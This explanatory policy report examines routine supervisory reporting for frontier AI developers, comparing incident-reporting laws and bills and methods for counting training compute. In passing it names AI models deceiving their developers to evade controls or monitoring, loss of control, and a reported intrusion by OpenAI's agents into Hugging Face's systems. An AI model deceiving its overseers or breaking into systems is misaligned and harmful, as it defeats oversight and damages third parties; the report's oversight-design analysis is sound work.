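# Supervisory telemetry for frontier AI developers: routine data that could flag risky deployments

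## What supervisory data are and why regulators want them

Supervisory telemetry is data that a company sends to a government supervisor on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, would report how much computing power they use, what they deploy and to whom, and what goes wrong. The supervisor is a public body with the power to obtain a company's private information and decide how to act on it.

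Governments want such data because developers hold the information that shows whether a deployment is risky. A developer's staff are the first to learn how well a model attacks computer systems, or how often a human checks the work of the company's AI agents. Outsiders may not know that the model exists. Leicht recounts in *Send Them In* that a week after the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model surprised new users, the company revealed that it was already using a stronger model on famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Many earlier governance proposals overlooked internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model in its own work, often before any public release, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

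Public records of AI failures come too late to help much. According to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), the public AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports at the time, but it covered only tangible harms from systems already in use. It left out near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. The paper also describes an information deficit between industry and government. As an example, it notes that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models on which chatbots run. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) had already listed registration and reporting requirements among three building blocks for regulating frontier models.

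### Information and discretion

Peter Wills makes the fullest argument for supervising AI developers in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI. He defines supervision as giving public servants strong powers to gather information and discretion to act on what they find. A bank supervisor, for example, can read internal risk assessments, interview employees at any level and look at a new product before it reaches the market. If something looks wrong, the supervisor can give informal advice, demand a change, delay a launch or move to formal enforcement.

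Supervision differs from ordinary inspection, such as checking a building against a code, because supervisors have discretion. A bank supervisor may object to a practice that no rule forbids. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, traces this discretion to the nineteenth century, when the federal Comptroller of the Currency could close a national bank for breaking the statute but had few milder tools. Examiners used the threat of closure to change imprudent conduct, and they let many small breaches pass because closing a bank also cut off credit.

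For AI, Wills proposes a statute forbidding certain activities, such as training a model above some amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would start with regular reports on the developer's activities, safety measures and test results, then ask further questions based on them.

### Four channels

Information can reach a supervisor, or the public, by four routes. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for a US federal law from the Washington policy nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, uses all four. It borrows from the quarterly and current reports that listed companies file with the US securities regulator.

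| Channel | What sets it off | Who sees it | Example from the blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine report | The calendar | The supervisor | Quarterly filing on how far AI systems do the developer's own research |
| Event report | Something has happened | The supervisor | Filing within four business days of discovering a material change in that automation; prompt reports of safety incidents |
| Examination | A scheduled review, or a suspicion | Examiners with access to records, staff or models | Standing review of safety practices; extra examinations for cause |
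| Public disclosure | A duty to publish | Everyone | Safety frameworks, test results at public release, a yearly aggregate report |

The first two channels are easy to confuse, but they fail in different ways. When no event report arrives, the supervisor cannot tell whether nothing happened or someone inside the company decided that what happened fell short of the legal definition. A routine report requires the developer to give a figure, even if it is zero, and the supervisor can compare it with the next quarter's figure.

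Who should receive information depends on what it covers. Kolt and colleagues would send details of upcoming training runs only to governments, but would share information about safety incidents and safeguards with governments, other developers and independent experts. Americans for Responsible Innovation would keep the quarterly filings confidential and require public summaries only of the part on safety, evaluation and oversight.

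Financial supervisors also distinguish off-site from on-site work, as Michael Bennett explains in an essay on the forum LessWrong. Off-site staff read the reports that companies submit, along with public information. On-site staff collect private information themselves, sometimes without leaving their own offices. Routine data support off-site work, but they contain only what the form asks for. For example, after the 2008 financial crisis, regulators made banks hold capital against every credit line they had committed to. Tarullo hears that some banks now offer more lines that are formally "uncommitted" while quietly assuring customers that they will honour them. Banks do not formally report uncommitted lines, so a supervisor will spot the practice only from inside the bank.

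### From a threshold to an exception

A law has to say which companies must report. The usual criterion is training compute, which regulators measure in FLOP, the number of floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication) in a training run. This is a total rather than a rate, so a cluster that sustains 10^19 operations per second needs about 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes covering developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year.

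Training compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the 10^26-operation threshold. They would apply the law to companies based on a measure such as yearly spending on research or computing, rather than on the properties of individual models. Their reasons are also relevant to routine data. Some of the risk comes from the software around a model and the computing power used to run it, and some comes from company conduct unrelated to any model's properties, such as how a company guards against sabotage by its own staff. A company also continues to report as its models are replaced, so its figures can be tracked over time.

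Supervisory staff cannot read everything every quarter, so they compute indicators, which are numbers derived from routine data in the same way each period. For example, Tarullo writes that until the 1980s, American banking agencies used minimum capital ratios only as guidelines. A bank that fell below one drew a supervisor's attention but had not broken a binding rule.

Suppose a bank has $62 million of equity (the owners' money, which absorbs losses first) and $1 billion of assets, and the guideline for its ratio of equity to assets is 6%. Its ratio is 6.2%. Over the next quarter it adds $100 million of assets and no equity, and the ratio drops to about 5.6% because the denominator, the amount of activity that a rate is divided by, has grown. The reading below 6% is an exception, an indicator value outside a limit set in advance, and it sends the case to a human analyst. If the new assets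 are Treasury bonds, the exception is a false alarm. If they are loans to a few property speculators, the analyst asks for the loan files. The guideline could also miss a bank that was well above 6% but held assets that made it too risky.

For an AI developer, the denominator might be agent-hours, the time that AI agents spend working. Thirty incidents in a million agent-hours is a hundred times the rate of thirty in a hundred million. The follow-up to an exception would be much the same as in banking. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account of a year at a supervised developer, the company hands much of its model testing to a new agent system. The share of testing that runs autonomously jumps, and the rate of human review falls. The company files a notice within four business days, and the lead examiner plans to check at her next examination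 whether the new review rate is real.

### Why supervision might suit AI

Wills argues that because the field moves quickly, a detailed rule about frontier models is likely to be out of date soon after a legislature passes it, while a supervisor can change its questions from one quarter to the next. Many of the gravest risks are still speculative, and supervision lets a government build expertise and an early-warning system now, hold off on rigid rules, and tighten quickly if evidence of danger appears. The companies also know far more than the state does. The same imbalance exists in aviation safety, nuclear power and drug regulation, and governments already supervise all three.

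Ball and Ramakrishnan are less committed to any particular set of duties, but they similarly say that the chief task of a frontier AI regime, for now, is arguably to reduce uncertainty about the size and nature of the risks. On that view, routine data are useful even in quarters when no exception appears.

In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills would allow supervision only where no other approach can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the danger of giving officials discretion, and supervision could succeed. People who agree that AI meets the second condition can still dispute whether it meets the other two.

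The dispute over necessity concerns private verifiers. A growing group of scholars and policymakers wants the state to license private organisations to certify developers against public safety goals. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes and opposes these proposals, while Ball himself favours a version. Americans for Responsible Innovation answers that no healthy market of such verifiers exists today. That is a good reason to begin with government examiners, but it does not show that nothing else could ever work.

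### Objections, and how well the replies hold up

Supervisors who spend years with one company, and who could earn several times their salary by joining it, may come to see things its way, a problem known as capture. Wills acknowledges this risk but argues that government can offer talented people public purpose and real decision-making authority. His longer article proposes more specific remedies, which Bennett quotes: rotating supervisors at least every five years, requiring a gap of several years before a supervisor may work for a supervised company, and examining one issue across several companies at once. These remedies are sensible, but they come from banking and similar fields, where supervision still sometimes fails, and rotation loses some of the company-specific knowledge that made the supervisor useful.

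Tarullo's evidence on those breakdowns is the most serious challenge to Wills's last condition. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic failed in the spring of 2023, although they had mostly complied with the applicable rules for most of the period under review. Reviews found supervisory shortcomings going back several years, under agency heads appointed by presidents of both parties. Tarullo acknowledges that three failures are only case studies, but he finds general causes behind them, and capture is not the main one. Superiors have trouble judging the work of line supervisors because the risks those supervisors look for are hard to see. When an agency tries to fix this by directing its supervisors more closely, it can discourage the judgement it employs them for. An agency supervising AI developers would face the same problem if it relied on a fixed list of indicators.

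Wills's short reply to the worry about arbitrary discretion is weak. He says that a good outcome depends on institutional design and on who gets the job, which is true of any agency. Americans for Responsible Innovation already complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier releases on unspecified criteria, and Fortune reports criticism from all sides that the rules remain unclear. The nonprofit's own blueprint has the better answer. It ties enforcement to criteria in the statute, makes an emergency order lapse after 72 hours unless the government goes to court, and bars any penalty for a truthful disclosure alone. These limits would govern how a supervisor acts but leave open how safe a developer has to be. Tarullo notes that Congress never decided how safe banks have to be, so people can partly blame supervision for almost any failure.

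The scope of regulation tends to grow. Wills would limit it to the most serious risks and to companies that pass a technical threshold. Bennett adds that privacy, discrimination and similar concerns need their own regulators, but admits that this is hard to achieve in practice. Drafting can make this worse. Under the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the regulator may add risk domains but may not remove one on its own authority, so the list can only grow unless Congress acts. The blueprint does include a clause that ends the whole regime after nine years unless Congress renews it.

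Supervision would also need funding. In a scenario from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the twelfth company to come under the law has a standing team of 10 to 12 examiners on site. If all twelve companies had teams that size, they would need 120 to 144 examiners. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that now tests models when developers volunteer them, has a budget of $15 million, according to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*. Dividing that budget among the examiners would provide $104,000 to $125,000 for each, with nothing left for computing or model testing. Fees on the supervised companies, the usual arrangement in finance, could easily cover the shortfall. The supervisor would also have to pay for security, because holding developers' secrets would make it a target for thieves.

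### Dedicated continuous supervision

Bennett defends outright the expensive form of supervision, which is continuous and dedicated. "Continuous" refers to how often information flows. Large banks send some reports daily and others weekly, monthly or quarterly, and supervisors add deeper inquiries. "Dedicated" means supervisory staff are assigned to one company. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight most important bank holding companies.

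Bennett argues that periodic inspections and standard reports cannot keep up with an industry where the stakes are high and conditions change fast. The more predictable a report is, the more easily a company can optimise against it. The companies are also hard to understand from outside, and the worst risks from AI may come between product releases, when a developer uses its newest model to help build the next one. The fictional examiner in *The Frontier Scenario* is on site every day, so she notices when an internal evaluation that used to take six weeks takes two, and she knows to ask why. Bennett accepts that such close attention makes sense only where accidents would be very harmful and there are few companies, and he counts three to six American companies at the frontier.

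Bennett also concedes that frontier AI has no consensus on how to measure a model's safety, whereas finance and nuclear power have widely agreed measures of risk. Banks use value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose, and nuclear engineers use core damage frequency, an estimate of how often a reactor core would suffer damage. Bennett thinks the lack of consensus strengthens the case for flexible supervision over fixed rules, and he is probably right about supervisors' discretion. But it weakens the case for collecting data on a schedule, because an indicator needs a unit that means the same thing in every filing.

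Bank regulators face a similar problem to AI regulators. Tarullo points out that nobody can observe a bank's risk of failure, so regulators use surrogates such as capital and liquidity. But they set the weights in those surrogates by studying how each class of asset performed in the past, and banks have a long record of bad loans. AI developers have no comparable record of losses, so a supervisor who started collecting their figures in the first quarter would still have to set the first limits largely by judgement.

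## What laws and bills already require developers to report

As of December 2026, frontier developers have reporting duties under California and European Union law. New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, and a bill in Congress would override much of the three states' laws. Developers mostly have to file event reports or prose summaries. None of these measures requires them to submit the same figures on a standard form every quarter, as banks do for their supervisors.

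### California

New York and Illinois copied most of the definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. The law covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the company and its affiliates also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it counts as a "large" frontier developer and has additional obligations. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

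Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The statute recognises four kinds:

- Someone gets at a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes to pass and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers injury.
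- A model uses deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test built to provoke it does not count.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

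These definitions exclude the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody is hurt, and nearly all near misses except those that meet the deception clause. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and SB 53 did not cover the attack. An intrusion that injures nobody and does less than a billion dollars of damage can only qualify under the deception clause, which concerns deception of the developer, not the victim. Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, calls the omission a mistake, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. In August OpenAI called for California to amend the framework and expand its safeguards, according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

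The deadline shortens to 24 hours when the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then notify an authority appropriate to the incident, such as the police, so the Office of Emergency Services may not be the first to hear.

The reporting form must have room for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. Only the date can be used in calculations, and it isn't enough to check whether a report met the deadline, which runs from discovery. If an incident happened on 1 March and the report arrived on 20 May, the Office could calculate a lag of 80 days but couldn't tell whether the report was late. The report would be on time if the developer discovered the incident on 10 May, but two months late if the developer discovered it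 on 5 March. The statute sets only the minimum contents of the form, so the Office could presumably add the date of discovery.

SB 53 also contains the closest thing to supervisory telemetry in force in the United States. Every three months, a large frontier developer must send the Office a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models. The developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the Office in writing.

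The statute does not specify what an assessment must measure. One company could comply by reporting the share of its research that AI agents carried out and how often staff reviewed the agents' work, while another could comply by sending two paragraphs concluding that the risk was low. On a literal reading, a company that made no assessment in a given quarter would have nothing to summarise, although its published safety framework must describe how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use.

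A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model, giving the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also publish their framework and follow it.

Enforcement of SB 53 is light. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that trained a model above 10^26 operations must report incidents but faces no fine under SB 53 if it doesn't. The Office must review the incident reports it gets from developers, but the California Legislature gave it no power to demand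 documents or question staff about them. The Office therefore doesn't yet meet the definition of supervision that Wills uses, because it only receives reports.

### New York and Illinois

On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that put New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in its final form, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), uses California's thresholds, definition of a critical safety incident and four reporting items. But in New York, reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises the state's banks and insurers.

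The deadline is also much shorter, at 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. If engineers learn facts on the morning of 1 March that make an incident likely, and an internal investigation confirms it on 10 March, the New York report is due on the morning of 4 March, because the 72 hours run from when the engineers learned those facts. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 10 March, which would make the report due on 25 March.

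Large developers must send New York the same quarterly summary of internal-use assessments, but the office has to agree to any alternative schedule. They must also file a disclosure statement listing their business names, addresses, contacts and owners, and renew it every two years or whenever something material changes. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. Going without one carries a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus whatever the developer owes towards the office's running costs. Other violations carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

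The New York State Senate also authorised the office to write rules and to consider additional reporting requirements where they would help safety and transparency, and this clause could matter more than all of the above. Its examples are modest (information after an incident, plans for sharing information, copies of safety frameworks), but it doesn't limit the office to them. The office could try to use it to require a quarterly table of figures.

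Illinois came third, when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). Its duties start on 1 January 2027, but large developers have until 1 January 2028 to publish a framework and begin yearly audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. The penalties and disclosure statement match New York's, except that developers must renew the statement every year.

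Two features are new. Large developers must put the risk summaries in their transparency reports into a machine-readable format, which neither California nor New York requires, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. They must also hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they complied with their own framework and the transparency duties. The auditor may see unredacted material, assesses the company's internal controls and describes any material deviations, but the copy that goes to the state may be redacted. The statute does not require the auditor to report any figures that could be compared across companies.

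### The European Union

The EU's requirements apply to smaller models than California's do. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff by the evaluation organisation METR, puts the threshold for the AI Act's safety requirements at 10^25 training operations for a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. A company whose largest model took 3 × 10^25 operations therefore has duties in the EU but none in California.

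The Act sets out the duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice spells out one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the companies that signed the Code's safety and security chapter. Meta declined, so it has to show compliance by other adequate means. Signatories report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, on a clock that depends on the harm:

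| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Someone dies | 10 days |
| Other grave harm, whether to people's health or basic rights, to property or to the environment | 15 days |

The follow-up requirements are stricter than those in the state laws. A signatory must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. In the three states, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" amend it. According to Kodama and Chen, European reports must include an analysis of root causes, the chain of events, any patterns found while monitoring the model in use, and corrective measures. These details are far more useful to an investigator than California's four items,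 but nearly all of them are narrative.

Signatories to the Code also give the AI Office a report on each covered model's risks and safeguards, and they update it at least every six months for their most capable models. Annex XI of the Act requires providers to document the computing power and time used for training and the known or estimated energy consumption, and to give this documentation to the AI Office on request.

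The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect in August 2026. Article 91 of the Act lets it require a provider to hand over documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for answering a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. Companies that have not signed the Code may face more requests for information because the AI Office knows less about how they comply, according to Commission guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen.

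Europe has figures from developers and the power to get more, but no fixed schedule for receiving them. To get them, the European Commission has to know which company to ask and when.

### The FRONTIER bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026, with four cosponsors from both parties. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which had set size thresholds by revenue alone. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could have trained frontier models and owed nothing under that draft. The bill closes this gap with three tiers:

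- Any developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations publishes transparency reports and reports incidents, whatever its revenue.
- A "large" developer also publishes a safety framework, hires an independent auditor each year and joins a public federal registry. The thresholds for this tier are $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over a rolling 36 months.
- A "very large" developer, with thresholds of $5 billion and $10 billion, also retains a licensed independent organisation to assess it continuously. About five companies would fall in this tier.

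Under the bill, developers would have to report incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours, down from 15 days in the earlier draft. The triggers are broader than in state law. Developers would have to report unauthorised access to model weights, loss of control of a model, and deception aimed at defeating the developer's controls, even if nobody was injured. If someone stole a copy of the weights but harmed nobody, the developer would not have to report it in California, New York or Illinois, but would have to report it within five days under the European Code and within 72 hours under the bill.

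The requirements for what a report must contain are less detailed than the criteria that trigger one. A report would have to give the incident's date, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use, though later regulations might add more. The Under Secretary would have no power to subpoena records or demand documents.

The bill's powers to intervene are much stronger. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million, with each day counted as a separate violation, and wilful violations would be crimes. A developer would get a quick hearing at which the government would bear the burden of proof.

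The Secretary could switch off a frontier model, but would have to base that decision on what companies and their assessors choose to write. Only the organisations that assess very large developers have a duty to escalate, and they must refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. In other cases, the Under Secretary does not have to pass an alarming report upward. The bill also appropriates no money for these measures.

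The bill would override state rules on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, and the sponsors' summary names all three state laws. If courts read "transparency" to include the quarterly summaries of internal-use assessments, the United States would lose its only scheduled filing on frontier risk, because the bill's main duties include no equivalent.

### A voluntary accord and an abandoned rule

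On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. No court can enforce the accord, so a supervisor could not use it to compel developers to report any data.

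The United States came close to a firmer requirement in September 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, proposed a rule called *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*. It would have applied to US companies that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, or that had a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and fast enough networking. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days, so the rule would have covered companies able to do a large training run as well as those that had done one.

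Companies would have notified the Bureau every quarter if they were doing either of these things or planned to within six months. The Bureau would then have sent questions about training, security, who held the model weights and the results of safety tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. Current laws lack this design, in which companies first report on a fixed schedule, their answer is close to yes or no, and a public official decides what to ask next.

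The Bureau's proposed reporting rule rested on an executive order by President Biden that invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industrial supply for national defence. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Bureau had issued a final rule. An agency can lose a reporting scheme in a day if it depends on an executive order, which is one argument for putting the next scheme in a statute.

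### The regimes side by side

| Regime and status | Who must report | Trigger and deadline | Recipient | Numbers required, or narrative only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Above 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million revenue | Critical safety incident: 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent. Internal-use summary: every 3 months | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for imminent danger | Narrative, apart from dates |
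| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | Incident: 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent. Internal-use summary: every 3 months. Disclosure statement: every 2 years | Office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for imminent danger | Narrative, apart from dates and ownership data; the office may add requirements |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Same as California | Incident: 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent. Internal-use summary: every 3 months. Audit: yearly from 2028 | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; a suitable authority for imminent danger | Narrative, apart from dates and ownership data; some summaries machine-readable |
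| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, in force | Above 10^25 operations | Serious incident: 2 to 15 days, then updates. Model report: before release, with updates | European AI Office | Mostly narrative; training compute and energy figures on request |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill | Above 10^26 operations; two higher tiers by revenue and spending | Incident: 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce | Narrative, apart from dates |
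| White House accord, voluntary | Six signatories | No enforceable trigger | None with legal powers | None enforceable |
| Commerce proposal of 2024, abandoned | Above 10^26 operations, or a cluster above 10^20 per second | Quarterly notice, then answers within 30 days | Bureau of Industry and Security | Threshold notice, then answers to questions |

### What a supervisor could compute from the filings

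The table mostly bears out the claim that existing duties produce documents a computer cannot screen, though the claim needs some trimming.

An office could already count incident reports, work out the share that involved internal use, measure the time between each incident and its report, and note which companies failed to send a quarterly summary. But the definitions of an incident are so narrow that most companies will report none in most years, and a count of zero for every company would not help an analyst decide which ones to examine. The office also could not turn its counts into rates, because none of the state laws requires companies to report a denominator such as agent-hours.

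A supervisor could use a language model to extract the figures from every quarterly summary and track them, but only for as long as the developer kept including them. Suppose a company writes in its first summary that staff reviewed 40% of the code its agents produced, and the next summary omits the figure. The rate may have fallen to 5%, or a different employee may have written the summary. A good analyst would call the company to ask, but in California the company could decline to answer, and omitting the figure would not in itself break any rule. Machine-readable summaries in Illinois have the same weakness, since a standard file format does not make two companies measure the same thing.

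There is no list of figures that developers must report. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes quarterly filings that would put part of such a list into statute. New York's office might create one sooner through its rule-making power, although a developer could argue in court that a table of operating figures goes beyond the examples in the clause. The FRONTIER Act would also override the rule if it passed.

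Outsiders have little evidence on how the reporting works in practice. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish every year, beginning on 1 January 2027, anonymised and aggregated information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. New York's equivalent reports start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. None of the three statutes requires anyone to publish how many quarterly summaries arrived, how many companies chose a different schedule, or how many summaries contained a number.

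## Compute data: how training and use are counted

Figures on computing power, or compute, are the easiest to demand because developers already collect them. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect frontier companies to track compute meticulously to control costs and plan infrastructure.

A compute form would have to separate three activities. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for successful attempts at tasks such as repairing a program. Inference means running a trained model, either for customers or for the developer's own staff. A quarterly form could ask for these figures:

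| Field | What the developer would report | What it could flag | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned training runs | Start date, length, chips and expected FLOP | A jump in scale from the developer's last model | The developer has reserved more capacity than it will use |
| Completed training runs | Dates and actual FLOP | A run that the developer never declared in advance, or one much larger than planned | Staff extended the run because the model was still improving |
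| Reinforcement learning | FLOP spent after pretraining | New abilities that the pretraining figure would not reveal | Routine tuning for a new product |
| Cluster size | Number and type of chips, and how they connect | Enough capacity for a run that is not on the form | The new chips serve customers |
| Split of compute | Amounts for training, experiments, customer use and internal use | A shift towards internal inference | The company has hired more staff |

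A supervisor needs developers' plans for training runs as well as reports on finished ones. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, puts the usual length of a leading model's training run at two to four months. A 90-day run that started the day after one quarterly filing would be almost over by the next. Erben and colleagues think a developer can be reasonably certain of a run's size in the last few weeks before the run starts, once the developer has committed the chips. It could then report the type and number of chips, the size of the dataset, and the shortest and longest duration it plans for.

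An analyst can look for an undeclared training run by comparing the chip-hours a developer has available with the chip-hours it reports using. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which could supply 216 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. If its reported uses add up to 150 million, 66 million are unaccounted for. A training run on 30,000 chips for the whole quarter would need about 65 million, so the gap is large enough to hide one. The analyst would have to ask the company about the gap, because the chips could also have been broken, idle or waiting for installation during those hours.

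A form that covered each cluster separately might miss a large training run split across several. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across multiple clusters because it needed more compute than any one could provide, according to its chief system architect, quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model.

### Counting operations

A developer can estimate training compute from the design of the model. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations for every parameter, or learned number, that it uses. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore:

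training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

With 4×10^11 active parameters and 4×10^13 tokens, that comes to 9.6×10^25 FLOP.

Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. Many large models contain specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few for each token. If the example model had 2×10^12 parameters in total and used a fifth of them for each token, an analyst who entered the full number would get 4.8×10^26, five times too high.

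The formula leaves out some arithmetic, mainly the work of relating distant parts of a long text to each other. The error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8×10^25 operations from the formula and 4.06×10^25 from a detailed count, a difference of about 6%. A bigger drawback for developers is having to disclose the size of the model and its dataset, which they may regard as trade secrets.

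### Counting chips

The other method starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Chips sometimes wait for data or for the results of earlier steps. Suppose the developer trained the same model for 90 days on 30,000 chips with a peak speed of 9.9×10^14 FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100. The run would take 9.2×10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation and 1.04×10^26 FLOP at 45%.

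The run crosses 10^26, the threshold in the American state laws, at a utilisation of about 43.3%. Whether the model counts as a frontier model could therefore depend on a few percentage points in a figure the developer measures. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the typical range for language models. Across that range, the compute estimate for the same chips and dates goes from 4.6×10^25 to 1.4×10^26.

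A chip's peak speed depends on the number format used in training. Chips typically work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an analyst who assumed the wrong format could misjudge that speed by a factor of two.

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe both methods. Developers must keep records of how they made their estimates, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The true total must be within 30% of the reported estimate, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A similar tolerance in the United States would let a developer report about 7.7×10^25 for a run that took 10^26. To catch every run above the threshold, a supervisor would have to check runs reported at or above that lower figure.

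Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulators because it is simple and reveals less about the model. A developer would need to send only average utilisation, the number of chips in use and the total running time, not a log for every chip. But the hardware method cannot separate two kinds of work that share a chip. Erben and colleagues would still have developers report by both methods, because a large mismatch could expose a false report. The two estimates can differ by up to a factor of two without anyone cheating, so the gap between 9.2×10^25 and 9.6×10^25 is no cause for suspicion.

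### Adding reinforcement learning

If the developer then spends another 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, the model exceeds 10^26 FLOP by either method, even at 40% utilisation, because California includes later training in its total. A form that covered only pretraining would miss the additional compute.

The form would also have to specify which parts of reinforcement learning count. The model first generates attempts at a task, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and then learns from them, which takes about six. If it learns once from everything it generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the 10^25 operations. The table shows the totals with and without that quarter.

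| Method | Pretraining only | With all reinforcement learning | Without the writing of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 9.6×10^25 | 1.06×10^26 | 1.04×10^26 |
| Hardware, 40% utilisation | 9.2×10^25 | 1.02×10^26 | 9.99×10^25 |
| Hardware, 45% utilisation | 1.04×10^26 | 1.14×10^26 | 1.11×10^26 |
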